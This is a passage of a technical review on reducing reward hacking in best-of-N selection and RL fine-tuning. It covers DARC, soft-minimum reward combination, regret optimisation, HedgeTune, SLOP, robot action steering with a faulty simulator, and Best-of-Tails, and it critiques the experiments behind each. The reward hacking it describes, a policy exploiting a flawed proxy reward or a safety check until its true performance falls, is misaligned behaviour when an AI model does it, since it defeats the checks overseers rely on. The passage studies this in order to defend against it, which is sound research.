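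| Selection rule | All prompts: mean / worst tenth | Most disputed fifth: mean / worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean rating | 7.56 / 6.73 | 7.62 / 6.10 |
| Penalty for unfamiliar outputs | 7.82 / 7.15 | 7.81 / 6.94 |
| DARC | 7.84 / 7.36 | 8.18 / 7.43 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 / 7.62 | 8.34 / 7.60 |

The second row is the caution method of Yu, Wu and Block. DARC also raised the mean rating, even compared with a rule that selects for the mean. The winner's curse may explain this. With few raters, an answer whose ratings vary widely is more likely to get a misleadingly high average, and DARC avoids such answers.

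The new ratings are a good measure of true reward, but this comparison used a fixed number of candidates. Zou and colleagues also varied that number and found that DARC-ε's advantage over best-of-N grew and then levelled off. They plotted only the difference between the two methods, so true reward could have fallen under both.

The larger tests of DARC used a reward model in place of the raters and measured how much its score changed when an answer's style was altered. This sensitivity had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for answer length and average score. DARC selects for low sensitivity, so the lower sensitivity reported in these tests is unsurprising. In another test, the same three reward models selected and judged the answers, so an error shared by all three would have gone unnoticed.

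### Variance across reward criteria

A developer who scores correctness, safety and format separately usually adds the scores up, so a policy can make up for failing one criterion by excelling at another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, discourage this trade. They sample a group of answers to each prompt and standardise each criterion's scores across the group, so that every criterion has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then combine an answer's standardised scores Z with a soft minimum:

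−(1/k) × log(average of exp(−k × Z) over the criteria).

This is the entropic formula again, with criteria in place of reward models and k in place of 1/β, so a larger k brings it closer to the plain minimum. Suppose one answer has standardised scores of 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0.9 on all four criteria. The first has the higher mean (1.0 against 0.9), but at k = 2 its soft minimum is −1.3, while the second's is 0.9.

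They trained models on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers against 5 to 17 criteria per question. They measured quality separately with HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose developers validated its scoring against physicians' preferences. Each cell gives the best score during training and then the final score after 300 steps, averaged over five runs.

| Way of combining criteria | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
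|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of standardised scores | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
| Minimum | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| Mean − variance | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.222 / 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

Quality declined under every rule as training continued, but much less under the soft minimum than under the mean. The soft minimum's advantage in peak quality was smaller, and negligible for the smallest model. Montero and colleagues chose k using HealthBench results for the 7-billion-parameter model, favouring settings with high quality at the end of training, so the other two model sizes provide a fairer test. Quality under the mean collapsed to 0.022 and 0.042, which could reflect unstable training rather than reward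 hacking. On a science benchmark, they found no clear difference between the rules, but they ran each setting only once.

The soft minimum may not work quite as its description suggests. Because scores are standardised within the group, an answer that fails a criterion which 15 of 16 answers pass scores about −3.8 on it, while an answer that fails a criterion which only one answer passes scores about −0.25. The rule therefore mainly penalises unusual failures rather than failures on the hardest criteria. Montero and colleagues' measurements fit this. The criterion on which the 3-billion-parameter model was weakest received almost exactly an equal share of the weight under the soft minimum, and 8% less than an equal share under the plain minimum.

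An unreliable judge can also cause too much weight to be put on the criterion it scores. When the researchers flipped half of one criterion's labels at random, its weight rose to 2.1 times an equal share under the minimum, but only 1.2 times under the soft minimum. HealthBench scores barely changed. But random errors are hard for a policy to exploit, and the experiment did not include a judge that consistently favours some feature such as length.

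### Worst-case regret over plausible rewards

A designer can consider every reward function close enough to the proxy instead of training several reward models. Standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these functions. Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that this is too pessimistic, and minimise worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function.

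In their version, the true scores of all possible answers to a prompt may differ from the proxy scores by at most δ in total. For a policy that gives answer i with probability πᵢ, where sᵢ is the answer's proxy score,

worst-case value = mean proxy score − δ × (largest πᵢ),

worst-case regret = δ + (largest value of sᵢ − δπᵢ) − mean proxy score.

The penalty in the first formula depends only on how concentrated the policy is, not on which answer it favours. The second formula gives a large value when an answer has a high score but a low probability, since that answer might be the one the policy should have given.

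Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0. Below δ = 1, both methods always give the first answer. Just above δ = 1, DRO switches to giving the first two answers with equal probability, and it does so until δ = 5. Regret optimisation shifts gradually, giving the second answer a probability of 8% at δ = 1.2, 25% at δ = 2 and 37.5% at δ = 4. If the proxy scores are right, regret optimisation gets a mean reward of 2.75 at δ = 2, compared with 2.5 for DRO.

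Wang and colleagues prove that regret optimisation never gets less true reward than DRO if the proxy ranks the answers correctly. But if the first answer above were a hack with a true reward of 0, regret optimisation would get 0.5 at δ = 2 and DRO would get 1.0. Neither method can move a hack below an answer with a lower proxy score.

For training, the method makes a small change to GRPO, adding a bonus for high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives. The bonus grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. In the small-model benchmark described earlier, a separate, larger reward model was used to track true reward as KL divergence grew. These are the highest true rewards, measured as gains over the starting policy.

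| Method | Peak true reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret optimisation | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret optimisation, bonus to one answer only | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

DRO and both ensembles did worse than no defence, although Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles helped. Regret optimisation had the highest peak, but at that peak the proxy overstated the gain by 1.10, only slightly less than under PPO (1.15). Wang and colleagues note that every method can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far.

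The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues used the larger reward model to configure the method as well as to measure the results. They used it to estimate the proxy's error when setting δ, and to tune the other settings on validation prompts. A developer without such a model would have to choose these settings some other way, and the version that gave the bonus to only one answer did worse than plain GRPO.

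## Softer selection, in language models and in robots

Regret optimisation relied on a larger reward model to choose its settings. Soft best-of-N has fewer settings, only the sample budget and the sharpness λ. The rule favours outputs with inflated scores if λ is too high, while it discards what the reward model gets right if λ is too low. Khalaf and colleagues showed how to compute a good λ from a set of outputs with known true rewards. Later researchers tuned selection in similar ways for groups of language models and for a robot arm.

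### When true reward has a single peak

The theory covers any method with one setting that always moves probability towards higher-scoring outputs as it increases. In best-of-N, that setting is N. Increasing N from 10 to 20 multiplies the selected output's probability density at score quantile u by 2u^10, which grows with u. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that, for these methods, expected true reward has at most one turning point as the setting increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (the usual pattern of reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking.

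They assume only that true reward is bounded, which is not enough. In the invented example from the first section, the top 1% of scores are faulty. If the top 0.01% are instead excellent, with a true reward of 1, best-of-N peaks at about 0.80 with six draws, falls to about 0.15 near N = 450, and climbs almost to 1 by N = 100,000, so it has two turning points. The proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

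The conclusion does hold if Q(u), the mean true reward at score quantile u, has at most one peak. Q then crosses any level at most twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. V(N) is an average of Q that puts increasing weight on high quantiles as N grows, and averages of this kind can't cross a level more often than Q does. So V(N) also has at most one peak. Assuming that Q has at most one peak is plausible for a reward model that is informative up to some score and misleading beyond it, but a developer would have to check it.

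### Best-of-Poisson

N is a coarse control when it is small, since a second draw already moves the winner's average quantile from 0.50 to 0.67. Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, makes the control continuous by randomising the number of draws. It takes one output plus a random number of extra ones, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring. The first output lies below quantile u with probability u, and all the extra ones do with probability e^(−μ(1−u)). Multiplying these and differentiating gives the winner's density,

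(1 + μu) × e^(−μ(1−u)).

This is very close to the ideal KL-penalised policy when scores are uniformly distributed. At the same average score, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.007 nats higher. A developer can therefore imitate that policy by adjusting a single number, without any training.

However, staying close to the ideal KL-penalised policy does not protect against a faulty reward model. In the invented example, expected true reward peaks at 0.796 for best-of-N, 0.790 for best-of-Poisson and 0.789 for the KL-penalised policy, so the choice of method hardly matters there. A bad setting, though, can lower the expected true reward of any of the three towards 0.1.

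### Finding the threshold with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing the setting:

1. Collect outputs from the reference policy, with a proxy reward and a true reward for each.
2. Replace each proxy reward by its quantile.
3. Search numerically for the setting at which expected true reward stops rising.

For best-of-N, the search looks for the N at which the derivative of V(N) is zero:

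∫ Q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0.

One of their toy examples can be solved exactly. Q(u) is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile, so V(N) is proportional to N/((N+12)(N+13)). This is highest at N = √156, or about 12.5, and 12 and 13 draws tie for the best result. If the best possible output has a true reward of 1, the average true reward is 0.19 with one draw, 0.68 with 12 and 0.32 with 80.

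The condition for soft best-of-N is easier to interpret. At the right λ, the covariance between true reward and score quantile, with each output weighted by its chance of selection, averages zero over sets of draws. Raising λ helps as long as, among the outputs the rule tends to pick, those with higher scores are still better. But the single-peak argument does not cover soft best-of-N with a finite number of draws, and Khalaf and colleagues found that simple estimates of the condition were numerically unstable.

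Tuning is done once, offline, and needs only the scores, not access to the model's internals. The true rewards can come from answer checking, a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Khalaf and colleagues describe the set of outputs needed as small, but its size depends on where in the score range the fault lies. Among 200 randomly drawn outputs, about two will score above the 99th percentile, so a fault confined to that range could easily be missed.

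### What tuning achieved in language models

In one experiment, Khalaf's team deliberately built a flawed proxy reward. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and set the proxy equal to the true reward, except near the top, where they reversed the order. They counted a selection as a success if its true reward was at least 10% higher than a random summary's. Even with only the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-N did about 10% better than plain best-of-N from around 50 draws onwards.

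They also tested naturally occurring faults using Coste's design, with reward models of the same small size and either clean or noisy labels. They varied the training data from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and had each reward model score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In these tests, they found good settings by an ordinary search over values.

Results varied a good deal between reward models. Hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and easier to see with less training data. Where it occurred, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ reached the same peak as tuned best-of-N, and its advantage was that true reward then stayed almost level as the budget grew. In some runs, true reward fell from the second draw onwards, and the best λ was zero, which means picking at random. In a few others, true reward fell or stayed flat at moderate budgets and rose only at large ones, so a search for the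 point of zero slope could return the worst setting instead of the best.

Tuning was still needed with larger reward models. Khalaf and colleagues report that, with reward models of 8 billion parameters, tuning also improved the trade-off between true reward and distance on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions.

### Fitting weights for several models

HedgeTune can only soften the response to one ranking. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend it to several models at once, which allows the ranking to change. In SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, each output y gets a probability proportional to

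p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × p₃(y)^w₃ × …

Each p is either a language model's probability for the output or exp(score) from a reward model. With one language model at weight 1 and one reward model at weight λ, the result is again the ideal KL-penalised policy.

The weights can take any value, including negative ones. Suppose one model gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a second gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With both weights at 1, the pool chooses A 27% of the time. If the second model is usually wrong and gets a weight of −1, the pool chooses A 86% of the time.

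To sample from the pool, the method draws N outputs from the first model and picks one with probability proportional to the product above divided by p₁(y). It divides by p₁(y) because the first model already produces outputs in proportion to p₁. To fit the weights, Wang and colleagues take a few hundred questions, score candidate answers with every model, check which are correct, and adjust the weights by gradient ascent to maximise the expected true reward of the selected answer.

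They first tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with an artificial reward model that favoured the right answer at a rate they controlled. They fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. Following the reward model alone gave whatever accuracy the researchers had set.

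The fitted pool generally did better than either model alone. As the reward model got worse, its fitted weight shrank. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the rate for random guessing, the weight turned negative, because a reward model that is wrong more often than chance is still informative if its scores are reversed. A version restricted to a single non-negative weight on the reward model, which is essentially HedgeTune, could only ignore such a reward model. The experiment favoured this approach because the reward model's error rate was the same during fitting and testing and there were at most five answers to choose from. A search over long texts can find errors that never appeared in the fitting questions.

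The second test used four small language models and no separate reward model. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each GSM8K problem, and all four scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over budgets of 20 to 200 answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | Single draw | Best-of-N, best scorer | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
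|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Best-of-N with one well-chosen scorer already gave most of the improvement over a single draw. Fitting the weights added 1 to 3 points for the three weaker generators and nothing for Phi-3.5, the strongest. For the two weakest, Phi-3.5 received by far the largest weight, so the pool mainly used a strong model to score a weak model's answers. Anyone who can run Phi-3.5 as a scorer could use it to generate the answer instead, and a single draw from it beats every pool in the first three rows.

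Always taking the highest pooled score also beat sampling in all four cases. Once the fitted weights had improved the ranking, softer selection only lowered accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tried calculating weights from the models' average scores and the correlations between them. The calculated weights did about as well as fitted ones on Qwen3's answers but no better than a single draw on Gemma's, probably because the models' scores were so highly correlated that the calculation became unstable. In their simplified theory, pools of models with correlated errors face the same limit that Afrin and Shihab derived for panels of judges.

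### Choosing a robot's actions with a flawed simulator

A robot can also use best-of-N, by proposing several movements and checking each in a simulator before acting. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), including all three inventors of SLOP, studied what happens when that simulator is wrong. They tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety (20 instructions at three levels of difficulty). This simulated benchmark limits how the robot may grasp objects and forbids contact with obstacles and human hands.

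At each decision, the policy proposes N short sequences of movements. The checking simulator predicts the next five control steps for each sequence and scores it, half for safety and half for task progress. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence and then decides again, for up to 200 steps.

Khattar and colleagues added errors only to the checking simulator. In two versions, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. In a third, random errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm shifted the predicted position of objects in each direction. The robot acted in an accurate simulator, which supplied two measures of true reward: the same five-step score without the errors, and safe completion, which means finishing the task without breaking any safety rule. The researchers ran each case ten times at each N from 1 to 75.

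More proposals still helped overall. Averaged over the three kinds of error, going from 1 to 75 proposals raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate checking simulator, the same increase brought safe completion to 49.8% and the share with a violation to 4.5%. The errors therefore removed about half of the gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the reduction in violations. With the accurate simulator, safe completion had already reached about 50% at five proposals, so the other 70 added little to it.

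Some tasks got worse as N grew. The table gives percentages.

| Tasks | Simulator error | N | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, hardest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82 → 70 | 10 → 18 |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34 → 14 | 4 → 16 |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level | Position noise | 30 → 75 | 32 → 20 | 14 → 18 |
| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50 → 10 | 0 → 0 |
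| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60 → 20 | 40 → 80 |

Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so some of the reversals may be chance. The first three rows have 50 episodes at each N, and the last two have only ten. The fall from 82% to 70% is a difference of six episodes. When they increased the number of runs per case from 10 to 18, safe completion in that group still fell, from 77% to 64%, but the decline in the second row became weaker.

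The first two rows may not be reward hacking either, since the predicted score also fell as the number of proposals rose from 30 to 75. The third row fits the definition better, because the average predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202 while the accurate score of the same actions fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. In another task, which involved placing a frying pan, the predicted score under position noise rose from 0.119 to 0.196 as proposals increased from 5 to 75. The robot almost never succeeded, whereas it always did with an accurate simulator and enough proposals. The part of the score that rewards carrying an object towards its target reaches its maximum once the object is 10 cm closer, so a 10 cm error can be scored as real progress.

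### Unsafe actions that look safe

The robot can choose an unsafe action for two reasons. The first is that the simulator predicts the violation, but the action's progress score outweighs the penalty. Changing the weights or rejecting every action with a predicted violation would prevent that. The second is that the simulator predicts no violation, which Khattar and colleagues call a missed unsafe choice.

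To count missed violations, they took saved decisions from the 40 cases at the two easier levels, under position noise. At each decision, they discarded every proposal with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. This led to 95 unsafe choices when they used the first 5 proposals and 161, or about one decision in a hundred, when they used all 75.

A filter that uses only the simulator's predictions cannot remove these choices, because the simulator predicts no violations for them, just as it does for safe actions. When one of them wins under the ordinary weighted score, it has the most predicted progress of all the actions that look safe, so the filter would select it again. A designer could reject more actions, for example by requiring a wide predicted distance from any obstacle, but that would also exclude many safe ones. Distinguishing the unsafe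 actions from the safe ones requires information from another source, such as a second simulator with different errors or a sensor on the arm.

The rise from 95 to 161 may overstate the effect of selection. With 5 proposals, the filter found no safe-looking option in 268 decisions, and the researchers left those decisions out. With 75 proposals, it always found one. Situations where all five proposals look unsafe are probably dangerous, and they could account for many of the 66 extra errors. The counts for the two faulty arms do not have this problem, because the number of decisions varied by less than 1%. As N grew, missed unsafe choices under the ordinary weighted score rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one.

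### Softer selection for the robot

Khattar and colleagues then kept N at 75 and tried soft best-of-N with λ at 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. They first divided the scores by their typical spread among the proposals at one decision, so that λ would be roughly comparable across all kinds of error. The table gives the percentage of safe completions, then of violations.

| Simulator error | Highest score | Soft selection | λ |
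|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7 / 7.8 | 53.0 / 5.2 | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8 / 9.5 | 52.2 / 7.2 | 8 |
| Position noise | 44.5 / 9.8 | 45.8 / 8.2 | 2 |

Selection had to be softest with the least reliable simulator. At λ = 2, a proposal that scores one standard deviation higher than another is about 7 times as likely to win. At λ = 16, a proposal with a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation is already 5 times as likely to win, so the choice is effectively among proposals nearly tied for the top score. At λ = 0.5, most of the gain over a single proposal disappeared.

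These improvements are modest. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a difference of 4 points is about one and a half standard errors. The table also shows only the best of four settings, chosen using the same episodes.

Soft selection with either faulty simulator also led to safe completion more often than always taking the highest score with the accurate simulator (49.8%). This could be chance, but it may mean that softness does more than guard against simulator errors. The score covers only the next five steps, so even a perfect prediction can favour a movement that leads nowhere, and some randomness may help the robot get unstuck. Running soft selection with the accurate simulator would test this explanation.

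### Where fitted weights helped and where they did harm

In the last experiment, Khattar and colleagues applied SLOP's fitting method to the robot's two scores. For each kind of error, they fitted one weight for safety and one for progress, using the accurate score as the true reward. For the faulty arms, they fitted the weights on three cases and tested them on the other 57. For position noise, they used all 60 cases for both fitting and testing, which favours the fitted weights. They compared the fitted weights with equal weights and soft selection at λ = 16.

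| Simulator error | Fitted weights: safety / progress | Safe completion (%) | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too strong | 5.8 / 12.1 | 52.3 → 53.9 | 5.4 → 4.4 |
| Arm too weak | 6.8 / 5.4 | 54.2 → 48.8 | 3.2 → 5.1 |
| Position noise | 0 / 8.4 | 45.5 → 47.7 | 8.5 → 9.2 |

Fitted weights helped most clearly in the hardest human-safety tasks with the strong arm, where safe completion had fallen from 82% to 70%. With fitted weights, it rose from 80% to 86% over the same range of N. Soft selection alone had not prevented the decline. At N = 75, it completed 34 of 50 episodes safely with the original weights, compared with 43 with the fitted weights.

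With the weak arm, fitting made both measures worse. It hardly changed the balance between safety and progress, but the fitted version also didn't divide the scores by their spread. That cut the influence of both scores to between a quarter and a third of its earlier level, as if λ had dropped from 16 to 4 or 5. The worse results may therefore have come from selection that was too soft, or from weights based on only 90 decisions in three tasks.

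Under position noise, the fitted safety weight was zero, so the robot ignored every violation its simulator predicted. Zero can be the right weight for maximizing the average score, which is the goal of the fitting, if the noise makes those predictions nearly worthless. Violations rose only from 51 to 55 in 600 episodes. But a calibration meant to make the robot more cautious had switched off its only check for collisions.

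## Setting caution from the spread of the scores

HedgeTune and SLOP both need a set of outputs with known true rewards. Best-of-Tails (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets its level of caution using only the proxy scores of the outputs drawn for a prompt. When many of those scores are near the top of the scale, it favors the highest-scoring outputs less strongly.

### From exponential to linear weights

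Best-of-Tails moves between the exponential weights of soft best-of-N and the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism, using the Tsallis divergence. If w is the ratio of new to reference probability, this is

D_α = (mean of w^α − 1) / (α(α − 1)),

where the mean runs over the reference policy's outputs. As α approaches 1, D_α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is half the chi-squared divergence, so β × D_α is then the penalty that Huang and colleagues used. (The paper's main text leaves out the α in the denominator, but its weights follow from this version.)

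Best-of-Tails draws N outputs, divides their scores by the highest possible score so that they run from 0 to 1, and picks one at random with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1) × score/β)^(1/(α−1)).

At α = 2 this is 1 + score/β, and as α approaches 1 it becomes exp(score/β). The table gives each output's chance of being selected for a sample of five, with β = 0.1.

| Score | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | Exact chi-squared policy |
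|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 6.6% | 10.8% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 8.9% | 21.5% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| 0.8 | 24.1% | 26.6% | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 32.2% | 27.0% | 53.3% |

The last column is the policy that maximises the score minus the chi-squared penalty, and it is much sharper than the α = 2 column. The exact solution shifts every score by a constant so that the weights average 1, and sets negative weights to zero. Best-of-Tails leaves out the constant and divides the weights by their sum instead. For exponential weights this makes no difference, because a constant shift multiplies them all by the same factor. For the linear weights at α = 2, it gives the exact policy for a stronger penalty, with strength β plus the mean score (0.74 here) instead of β (0.1).

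Lowering β therefore can't make the α = 2 rule concentrate on the highest-scoring of these five outputs. As β goes to zero, each output's probability becomes proportional to its score, and that output's probability never exceeds 28%.

### Heavy tails on a bounded scale

Hsu and colleagues choose α using each output's gap, which is 1 minus its score. They assume that the share of a prompt's outputs with a gap below u is u^(1/k), where k varies by prompt. If k = 1, scores are spread evenly and 10% of outputs score above 0.9. That share rises to 77% if k = 9 and falls to 0.1% if k = 1/3. They call the tail heavy when k is large, because 1/gap then has a power-law tail that falls slowly.

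A heavy tail here, meaning a large k, shows only that high scores are common. In the earlier sections, a heavy error tail meant that a rare output could have an enormous error, but no error can exceed 1 if both rewards lie between 0 and 1. A question that the policy nearly always answers correctly would have a heavy tail in the present sense if the reward model scored correct answers close to the maximum.

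The method estimates k separately for each prompt:

1. Sort the N scores and take the top K, where K is about √N.
2. For each of these, take the logarithm of the next-highest output's gap (number K + 1) divided by this output's gap. The average is the Hill estimate of k.
3. Set α = 1 + k/(k + k₀), where k₀ is the median estimate across prompts.

Suppose K = 3 and the four highest scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92. The fourth score is 0.08 below 1, which is 8, 4 and 2 times the gaps for the other three, so the estimate is 1.39. With k₀ = 0.5, α is 1.73. If the four highest scores were instead 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.44, the estimate would be 0.22 and α would be 1.31.

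Because k₀ is a median, about half the prompts get α above 1.5 whether the reward model is excellent or useless. The method can apply more caution to some prompts than to others, but the overall level of caution does not depend on how reliable the reward model is.

The estimate also depends on the highest possible score, and many reward models have no natural maximum. Doubling the maximum in the example would lower the first prompt's estimate from 1.39 to 0.05, though recomputing the median would offset part of the change. Gui and colleagues left Best-of-Tails out of their comparison partly because their data did not determine the maximum.

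### Gain against distortion

The case for the rule rests on an upper bound on regret, here the true reward lost relative to the best policy. Apart from a part that is the same for every method, the bound is

2 × exp(−N/peak) + ε × distortion − gain.

The gain is the rise in mean proxy score. The distortion is √(1 + χ²), and multiplying it by the reward model's RMS error ε gives the chi-squared section's Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the mean error. The peak is the largest weight divided by the average weight. N must be well above the peak for the sample to approximate the intended policy.

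Hsu and colleagues approximate these quantities for very large and very small k, using the same β for both kinds of weight. For large k, they estimate that exponential weights have a distortion of 1 + 1/(4β²k), which grows rapidly as β shrinks, while the distortion of linear weights stays small. For small k, they find that both have about the same distortion and that exponential weights have a slightly higher gain. They conclude that α should be near 2 for heavy tails and near 1 for light tails.

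These approximations fail when β is small, and one of the paper's tests uses β = 0.01. The assumed score distribution is simple enough that the exact values can be calculated.

| k | Weights | Distortion, approximate | Distortion, exact | Gain, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (heavy) | Exponential | 279 | 1.28 | 0.099 |
| 9 (heavy) | Linear | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 (light) | Exponential | 51 | 164,000 | 0.809 |
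| 0.1 (light) | Linear | 51 | 1.29 | 0.068 |

At this β, exponential weights are far more dangerous in the light-tailed case, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. A sample of 1,024 outputs would limit the distortion to 32, still far above 1.28. Favouring the top scores mostly selects outputs that the reference policy produces anyway when most outputs score near the maximum, but it puts nearly all the probability on a few unusual outputs when high scores are very rare. For k = 9 and large N, exponential weights even have the better bound unless the RMS error exceeds about 0.21.

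Comparing the two penalties at equal β is also unfair, because a designer can tune β separately for each. When N is large, the bound depends only on gain and distortion, and the exact chi-squared policy has the highest possible gain for any given distortion. A well-tuned chi-squared penalty therefore minimises the bound for every k, so the bound doesn't justify moving towards KL when tails are light. But a method with a worse upper bound can still do better in practice.

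### The experiments

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B wrote the answers, and the true reward was whether an answer was correct. The proxies were the same four reward models that Huang and colleagues had used, including OASST and ARMO-RM. Hsu and colleagues also tested Best-of-Tails on open-ended instructions from AlpacaFarm. There, Pythia-1.4B wrote the answers, and the true reward came from a separate reward model trained from LLaMA-7B on human preferences.

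They generated 4,096 answers to each question (12,600 for AlpacaFarm), drew samples of N answers from them, with N from 1 to 1,024, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They plotted true reward against proxy reward as N grew, and they say more about which way the curves differ than by how much.

True reward rose at first under every method. At large N, it often fell under best-of-N and soft best-of-N while the proxy reward kept rising, both on AlpacaFarm and on the tasks with checkable answers. Under the fixed chi-squared method, true reward did not fall, but true and proxy reward both stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true reward than the chi-squared method and avoided the decline at large N.

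Best-of-Tails's advantage varied with the models and task. It beat all the other methods on MATH with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model, only matched best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and the Llama reward model, and behaved like the chi-squared method on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma reward model. Small differences on MMLU mean little because, with 200 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points. Repeated draws from the same answers don't reduce that error.

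The early levelling-off is good evidence that a fixed, very soft rule wastes samples, but weaker evidence against InferenceTimePessimism. The paper's analysis gives the chi-squared method the weight 1 + score/β, which omits the constant. In a separate GSM8K test at N = 1,024, that method's performance stayed stable as β went from 1 down to 0.001. This is the expected result if the constant is omitted, whereas the exact policy would have come close to plain best-of-N. The earlier results support this, since Huang and colleagues' method, with its best β, almost matched best-of-N on MATH with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model.

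The missing constant affects Best-of-Tails too. When β is small, the published rule picks each output with probability roughly proportional to score^(1 + k₀/k). For a prompt with the median k, the exponent is 2, so an output scoring 0.9 is only about four times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.45. If the experiments followed the published rule, much of the benefit may have come from a moderate level of softness rather than from adapting that level to each prompt.

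Testing a fixed α of 1.5 on every prompt would help separate these explanations, but the comparisons use only α = 1 and α = 2 as fixed settings. Hsu and colleagues varied k₀ from 0.001 to 5, with β at 0.01, and found that intermediate values worked better than either extreme. This shows that some α between 1 and 2 is useful on that task, but not that prompts with higher k need a higher α.

### Noise in the estimate

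Hsu and colleagues warn that the Hill estimate can be noisy below about 50 samples. Its relative standard error is roughly 1/√K, which is 38% at N = 50 and 18% at N = 1,024. The effect on α is smaller. For a prompt with the median k, a 38% error moves α from 1.5 to about 1.4 or 1.6.

They argue that one tail number takes fewer samples to estimate than a whole score distribution. With K = √N, however, the error falls only as N^(−1/4), slower than the N^(−2/5) they quote for estimating a smooth distribution. They also acknowledge that the formula for α is a heuristic, that K and k₀ need validation, and that scores with several separate peaks can distort the estimate. Separate peaks seem likely whenever a reward model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

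### Identical scores, opposite results

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. With many draws, the group whose scores have the heavier upper tail wins. Best-of-N can therefore keep improving even when the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed in the usual, unbounded sense, as long as correct answers dominate the highest scores.

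Suppose half the answers to a question have Gaussian scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other half have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. If only the first group is correct, the accuracy of best-of-N rises at first and then falls towards zero as N grows. If only the second group is correct, accuracy dips at first and then rises towards 100%. The combined distribution of scores is the same in both cases, so Best-of-Tails would choose the same α for both. This fits Gui and colleagues' finding that score spread alone predicts hacking poorly.

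Yano and colleagues nevertheless propose a stopping rule that needs no labels, by assuming which group is which. After at least 32 draws, the rule fits two Gaussian distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other is more widely spread, its highest score should eventually overtake, at about

N = exp(difference in means² / (2 × difference in standard deviations²)).

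In the example, that is about 7 draws, so the rule would stop at its minimum of 32. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the number would be about 260 draws.

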